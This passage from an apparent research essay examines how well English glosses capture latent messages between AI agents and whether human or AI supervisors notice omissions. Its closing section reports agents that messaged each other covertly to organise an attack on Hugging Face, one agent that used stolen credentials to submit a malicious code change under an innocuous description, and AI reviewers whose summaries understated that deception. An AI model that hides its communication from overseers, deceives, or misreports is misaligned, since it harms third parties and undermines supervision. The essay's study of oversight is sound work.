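These samples are small, with 40 questions and one run, so each question is worth 2.5 points. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the 95 percent interval for the content's contribution runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. Zhang and Emu could not establish that any of the content or self-substitution effects they plotted was within 1 point of zero.

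Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions and five runs, and found a content effect on GSM8K of 1.52 points for the smaller model and exactly zero for the larger model. The two studies used different questions, but the larger study gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Both suggest that content helped the smaller model on this benchmark.

The self-substitution gap is another reason for caution. On GSM8K, the smaller model did better with the speaker's message than with a mismatched one, but it did about as well with its own message as with the speaker's. The difference was 2.00 points in favour of its own message, with an interval that includes zero. The listener was probably using content it could have worked out alone.

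### Similar accuracy can hide different answers

Accuracy can stay the same while the listener's answers change. On MedQA, the listener got about a quarter of the questions wrong with either the right cache or a mismatched one. If those errors fell on different questions, its answers could have differed on up to half of the questions. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B scored 93.7 percent with both caches, its answers could have differed on at most 13 percent.

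In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer each question alone, then reconsider after receiving a message from one of the others. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong listeners that became right after hearing from a speaker that was right. The preservation rate is the share of initially right listeners that stayed right after hearing from a speaker that was wrong. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-4B on MedQA. The overall accuracies are partly estimates because the researchers didn't rerun every question.

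| Message | Overall accuracy | Correction rate | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the listener reconsiders | 70.3 | 6.9 | 98.3 |
| The speaker's full reasoning in text | 70.9 | 80.2 | 42.2 |
| Hidden states (StateBridge) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 71.6 |
| Cache (adapted from LatentMAS) | 69.9 | 69.8 | 32.8 |

Listeners often changed their answers after receiving messages, but the helpful changes roughly cancelled out the harmful ones, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. On the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it, telling listeners to verify messages in a structured way made them keep more of their right answers but correct fewer wrong ones, whatever the type of message. What a listener uses therefore depends on its instructions as well as on the message, so its context C should include those instructions.

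A changed answer does not prove that the listener used the message's content. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) found that a text message about a different question changed between 4 and 30 percent of the listener's answers. Rotating the order of the answer options changed between 7 and 75 percent, although the listener gave identical answers when its input stayed the same. A count of changed answers is hard to interpret without baselines like these.

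### Content the listener already has

Probing studies address signalling. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that agents' hidden states in a latent system indicate whether an answer is correct, most clearly in the middle layers. But the signal is just as strong in a single model working alone, and the agents' states are highly redundant with one another. A message can therefore score well on positive signalling by containing information the listener also has.

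The listener's context also affects how much of a cache it needs. *See What I See, Know What I Think* divided a cache into 288 groups of keys and values and set some of them to zero. When the listener could see the question, the 10 groups ranked most important gave 88.3 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91.7 percent with all 288. When it couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

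Ten randomly chosen groups worked about as well as the 10 best-ranked, so a listener that sees the question may hardly have needed the cache. The choice mattered with 50 groups, where a random selection scored 60.5 percent and the best-ranked scored 87.6 percent. A poor selection can interfere with the listener's own work. A natural-language description of the full cache would mostly cover material that makes no difference to a listener that sees the question.

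### Latent messages compared with text

Comparing latent messages with text helps evaluate glosses because it shows whether a listener loses anything when it receives words. Zou and colleagues report that latent messages do better than text on average, but not on every task. On the easier ARC questions, the smallest model scored 98.6 percent with latent messages and 96.4 percent with text, while the next larger model scored 98.8 percent with latent messages and 99.1 percent with text.

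The experiment closest to giving the listener a gloss is a test by Zou and colleagues that Cheng and colleagues examined. The agents reasoned in hidden states but passed on decoded text, cut to the last 128 tokens, instead of a cache. Accuracy fell, to 85.5 percent on GSM8K. Agents that reasoned and communicated in full text scored 92.3 percent. The loss may therefore be due to the cut or to the decoding method, which Zou and colleagues did not specify, so it is not good evidence that English can't express what the cache contained.

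*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* found that text worked better than latent messages for writing code. It also tested the matrix that LatentMAS uses to turn hidden states back into valid inputs. Replacing this matrix with the identity matrix caused no statistically significant loss on any task, and a random matrix with matching spectral properties did better than the original on code. The matrix apparently contributes little to what the agents communicate.

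The strongest results for latent messages come from *See What I See, Know What I Think*, where a trained converter passes caches between different models. When the listener couldn't see the question, the converted caches gave 82 to 91 percent accuracy on GSM8K across six pairs of models, compared with 19 to 57 percent for text messages. When the listener could see the question, the caches still did better than text on the three benchmarks used in training, but worse on a general knowledge test and in five of six comparisons on MedQA.

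In one of these experiments, two agents each read some documents, and a third, the listener, had to answer a question about them. The listener gave exactly the right answer 56 percent of the time from the converted caches and 24 percent when it received the complete documents as text. The text omitted nothing, so the caches must have done better because the listener could use them more easily, probably because the researchers had trained the converter on this task.

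### What the message adds for predicting the listener's action

The audits show how much a message's content affects the listener, and the omission loss shows how much of the content a gloss leaves out. A single quantity can combine them by asking how much the message still helps to predict the listener's action A once the gloss and the listener's context C are known:

I(A;M|G,C) = H(A|G,C) − H(A|M,C)

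The equality holds if the translator worked only from the message. This residual can be zero even if the gloss leaves out much of the speaker's state.

Suppose a message gives one of four places, whether the trip is urgent, and which of two doors to use, with all combinations equally likely. The listener already knows whether the place is on the north–south road or the east–west road, so the place gives it only 1 new bit. It always goes to the correct place, but it takes the left door whichever door the message gives. It hurries on 90 percent of urgent trips and 10 percent of the others.

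Given its context, the message carries 3 bits of information about the speaker's state, but its effect on the listener's action is 1.53 bits. The place determines 1 bit of the action. Urgency accounts for the other 0.53 bits, because the message reduces the uncertainty about whether the listener hurries from 1 bit to 0.47.

| What the gloss states | Omission loss about the state (bits) | Residual about the action (bits) |
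|---|---|---|
| Place | 2 | 0.53 |
| Place and door | 1 | 0.53 |
| Place and urgency | 1 | 0 |
| Urgency | 2 | 1 |
| Place, urgency and door | 0 | 0 |

The second and third glosses have the same omission loss, but only the third contains all the message's information about what the listener will do. Adding the door to the first gloss halves its omission loss but doesn't help predict the listener's behavior. Wenzel's count of features that disappear in text has a similar limitation, because it includes even features that a listener doesn't act on.

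Neither audit reports this residual, because neither translated the messages. The paired predictors described earlier can estimate it if they predict the action instead of the state. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* uses an early version of the message-based predictor, a classifier that predicts actions from messages, but has no gloss for comparison.

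Estimates of the residual from a record of ordinary exchanges can reflect correlation rather than the listener's use of the message. Suppose the listener hurries because it can see an alarm light, and nobody recorded the light as part of its context. A message about urgency will then predict the hurrying even though the listener ignored the message. To prevent this, the experimenter can rerun the listener with messages drawn at random from other exchanges, have the translator gloss each delivered message, and train the predictors on the results. The random draw breaks any link between the message and the light. The experimenter can draw from exchanges with the same recorded context to avoid impossible combinations, such as a message about north for a listener that expects the east–west road.

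The residual can also be large because the listener is deterministic and sensitive to small, irrelevant changes in the message. The exact message then determines the action but the gloss doesn't, so strictly speaking, the residual includes all of this sensitivity. A trained predictor will probably miss most of it, because the resulting changes in action follow no pattern it could learn. A limited predictor may therefore give a more useful figure here.

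The choice of the action A limits how large the residual can be. If A is only whether the answer is correct, the residual can't exceed 1 bit and misses any change from one wrong answer to another. If A is the choice among four options, the limit is 2 bits. A listener may also pass on information that it doesn't use. In LatentMAS, each agent hands the next a cache that can include what it received from earlier agents, so a fact that the critic ignores may still change the solver's answer. For a chain of agents, A should therefore include the final answer as well as the next agent's output.

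## What readers miss in a fluent gloss

A supervisor usually sees only the English gloss and must decide whether to rely on it without the original message or the speaker's state to compare it with.

A false statement in a gloss can conflict with something the supervisor sees later. If the gloss is "Go north, no hurry" and the listener runs, the supervisor has reason to doubt the gloss. An omission is harder to notice. "Go north" fits both running and walking, so the listener's speed can't contradict it. To find the omission, the supervisor would have to ask why the listener runs on some trips, and its speed could have many causes other than the message.

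### Readers with half the information

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested whether people notice that they have only part of the relevant information. They asked 1,261 people to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and to recommend whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. A second group read only the neutral fact and the arguments for merging, and a third read only the neutral fact and the arguments against.

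Readers of the partial articles rated the adequacy of their information and their competence to decide as highly as readers of the full article did. They were also more confident, scoring 71 out of 100 compared with 65. But the omission had a large effect on their recommendations. Fifty-five percent of full-article readers supported merging, compared with about 88 percent of those who saw only the arguments for it and about 23 percent of those who saw only the arguments against it.

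Some of the partial readers then received the other arguments. About two-thirds kept their original recommendation, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67. The decision was hypothetical, so people may be more careful when the stakes are real. But a debate about merging two schools obviously has two sides, while a supervisor who reads "Go north" gets no hint that trips differ in urgency.

Research has found that consumers also overlook missing information. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, alerting people that something may be missing helps. For messages made of discrete symbols, a translator could give this alert automatically by printing the score −log₂ p(m|g) beside each gloss.

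### Looking for omissions when the original is readable

Omissions are common even when the source is a human language. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited language models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and found 169 major errors. Omitted or truncated text was the most common kind of major error, but it was less common among minor errors.

A reviewer who has the original could in principle find every omission, but language models are poor at this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one in which a single fact had been removed, added or altered, and asked language models to score the notes against the transcript. Across eight judge designs, the models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of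 the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

People may notice omissions better than machine judges do. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, and they conclude that difficulty with omissions seems characteristic of machine judges. But physicians know what a medical note should contain, so a missing allergy may stand out to them. Supervisors have no such expectations about messages from unfamiliar agents, so they are probably more like the readers of the school article.

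The machine judges did better with a more specific task. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing. This procedure flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the correct notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of the correct ones. Both had trouble when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

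The same procedure would work for a gloss only if someone could list what the message contains, which is easy in a communication game but not for a latent message. A list of facts also doesn't show which ones matter. When two models graded the importance of the same details without a written standard, their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, agreement was 0.66, although the two figures come from different pairs of models and different details. Reports that weight omissions by their stakes would need similar criteria.

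### Fluent translations and trust

Readers who don't know the source language can judge how natural a translation sounds but not whether it is accurate. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people five machine translations of news, each followed by a human translation. The fourth machine translation was either good, clumsy but roughly accurate, or fluent with the wrong meaning. After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31. After the misleading one it fell by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation.

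Readers of the misleading translation had taken in its wrong meaning, as their answers to a question showed. Their trust in it didn't fall when they saw the human translation. They may not have noticed the contradiction; Martindale and Carpuat didn't test whether they had understood the human version. The experiment was a pilot with one example of each kind of error. Fluent translations with the wrong meaning made up about 1 percent of the output in the translation competition that supplied the examples. An average score for those systems would barely reflect such errors, as with the urgent trips that make up 1 percent of messages.

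Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, ran a larger experiment in a museum, where translation errors could affect visitors' decisions. Each of 452 visitors saw four Spanish messages with English translations, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. Two of the translations contained errors. For example, a sentence about stepping on letters and signs in many languages was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which fitted a picture of notes stuck to a wall better than the correct picture of a floor.

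Only visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings, and those with none noticed neither. The misleading translations made both groups choose the wrong picture more often. The type of error had no significant effect on how confident visitors were in their choices.

In this experiment, a wrong meaning sometimes did not affect the choice between the pictures. Visitors who saw these harmless errors were slightly more willing to use the translator again than visitors whose errors led to a wrong answer (3.00 compared with 2.90 out of 5). Supervisors could develop the same misplaced trust if a gloss omits a distinction that rarely affects the outcomes they see.

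Both experiments tested wrong meanings and did not isolate omissions. A reader could in principle discover a wrong meaning by comparing the translation with the original. A missing distinction should be at least as hard to notice, but that is an inference from these results and the school experiment.

Translating a text back into the reader's language can help. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) summarises several experiments with mixed results. In one with 52 people, back-translation raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. In another, physicians caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often with a back-translation than with an automatic quality estimate. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) tested four kinds of feedback on English speakers deciding whether Spanish translations were safe to share, and back-translation improved their decisions the most.

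In these cases the reader knew the language of the original and could compare the back-translation with it. A supervisor of agents doesn't understand the original message and can only start from the English. Suppose the supervisor translates "Go north" into an agent message and back. The urgent message and the ordinary one are both glossed as "Go north", so the English comes back unchanged even though the gloss omits 1 bit of either message.

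### Predicting a model's behaviour from an explanation

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems can test what a reader learned by asking them to predict what the system will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five methods of explaining a model's decisions and found clear evidence in very few cases that they helped people predict its behaviour. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped. Asking supervisors whether a gloss seems clear or complete is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can predict from it.

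*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) judges an explanation by whether people can use it to predict the model's output on new inputs, and whether those predictions are right. Readers may also answer that they cannot tell. Given the gloss "Go north", a reader would correctly predict where the listener goes, but answer "cannot tell" when asked whether it will hurry. That answer reveals the omission, but only if the experimenter asks about hurrying. It also distinguishes an incomplete gloss from a false one, which would lead readers to make confident wrong predictions.

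Explanations from recent language models do somewhat better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their own answers, and other models used the explanations to predict the first models' behaviour. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Even the best explanations left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

The predictors in that experiment were models, and human readers may gain more or less from the same text. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that a language model can predict the answer without using the explanation. This resembles the leakage problem with translators, and a mismatched explanation would test for it just as a mismatched message tests for leakage. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human and model readers, who predict in two phases to measure what the explanation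 adds. Listener prediction similarly compares predictors with and without the gloss.

### Four real exchanges

Few people have tested readers on glosses of real agents' messages, but several exchanges have drawn public attention. We can compare these exchanges by asking whether an outsider could read them and whether their renderings were complete.

| Exchange | Readable to an outsider? | Complete rendering? |
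|---|---|---|
| Voice agents that switched to sound codes, 2025 | Not by ear | Yes, if the decoder returns the original text |
| Negotiating chatbots, 2017 | The words, but not the offers | Unknown, and headlines omitted the offers |
| Models' written reasoning, 2025 | Apparently, but some words had unusual senses | Unknown |
| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | Only with a lot of context | No, and investigators found errors |

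These cases show that misreadings and omissions happen outside experiments. They can't be used to estimate a rate, because we know only about the ones where somebody noticed something strange.

The voice agents come from a hackathon in London, where two developers built a tool called GibberLink. *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes two agents that begin a conversation in human language and switch to sound signals once one identifies the other as an AI and the other agrees. ElevenLabs, which ran the hackathon, presents this as "AI's secret language" on its own page, also titled *Gibberlink*. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calls it a protocol that no human listener could follow.

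To someone listening without equipment, the exchange sounds like noise. But the sounds come from ggwave, a program that encodes small pieces of data as short bursts of sound, and the receiving agent has to decode them. If the data is the text of a sentence, anyone who runs the decoder on a clear recording should get the same sentence, letter by letter. The rendering would then have no omission loss.

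Facebook's negotiating chatbots, by contrast, used English words. Researchers trained them to divide books, hats and balls between themselves, first on human dialogues and then by having them practise against each other. Some conversations came to include lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, though many journalists reported that a secret language had forced the company to shut the bots down.

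The repetition may have stood for a quantity or been a meaningless by-product of training. The gloss "They invented a secret language" fits every such line equally well, so it gives no information about any particular offer. An experimenter could have looked for a meaning by changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the other bot accepted a different division.

Text can also seem to need no gloss. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in unusual senses in their written reasoning. A model writes this reasoning for its own use before it answers, not for another agent, but supervisors read it as they would read agent messages. A person who assumes the dictionary meaning is glossing the text without realising it, and may be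 wrong about what the model is doing.

People often overlook such differences even with each other. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that others shared their meaning. A reader who finds a word easy to understand therefore has little evidence that the writer meant the same thing by it.

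The most detailed account of people trying to read agents' messages is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks in July 2026. The agents had found a way to message each other and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The first message on their main channel was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, though METR's investigators had expected them to struggle. The investigators suggest that the agents shared context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

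Without that context, the investigators first took "PHASEONE" to be a phase of a collective project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. A translation that mentioned "phase one of the project" would have sounded reasonable but been wrong.

METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to review, so it had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents. One of these summarized an episode in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocuous description. METR considered the summary substantially misleading because it did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first summary had overstated the concern. METR saw no specific evidence that either reviewing agent had intentionally understated the deception.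 The investigators could correct the summary by going back to the transcript, which a reader with only the gloss cannot do.

METR's report also contains paraphrases, because OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. The report puts paraphrases in curly brackets and uses angle brackets for the parts whose meaning the investigators were unsure of. Translators of agent messages could use the same convention to show readers where a gloss is a guess, but brackets cannot mark a distinction that the translator missed.
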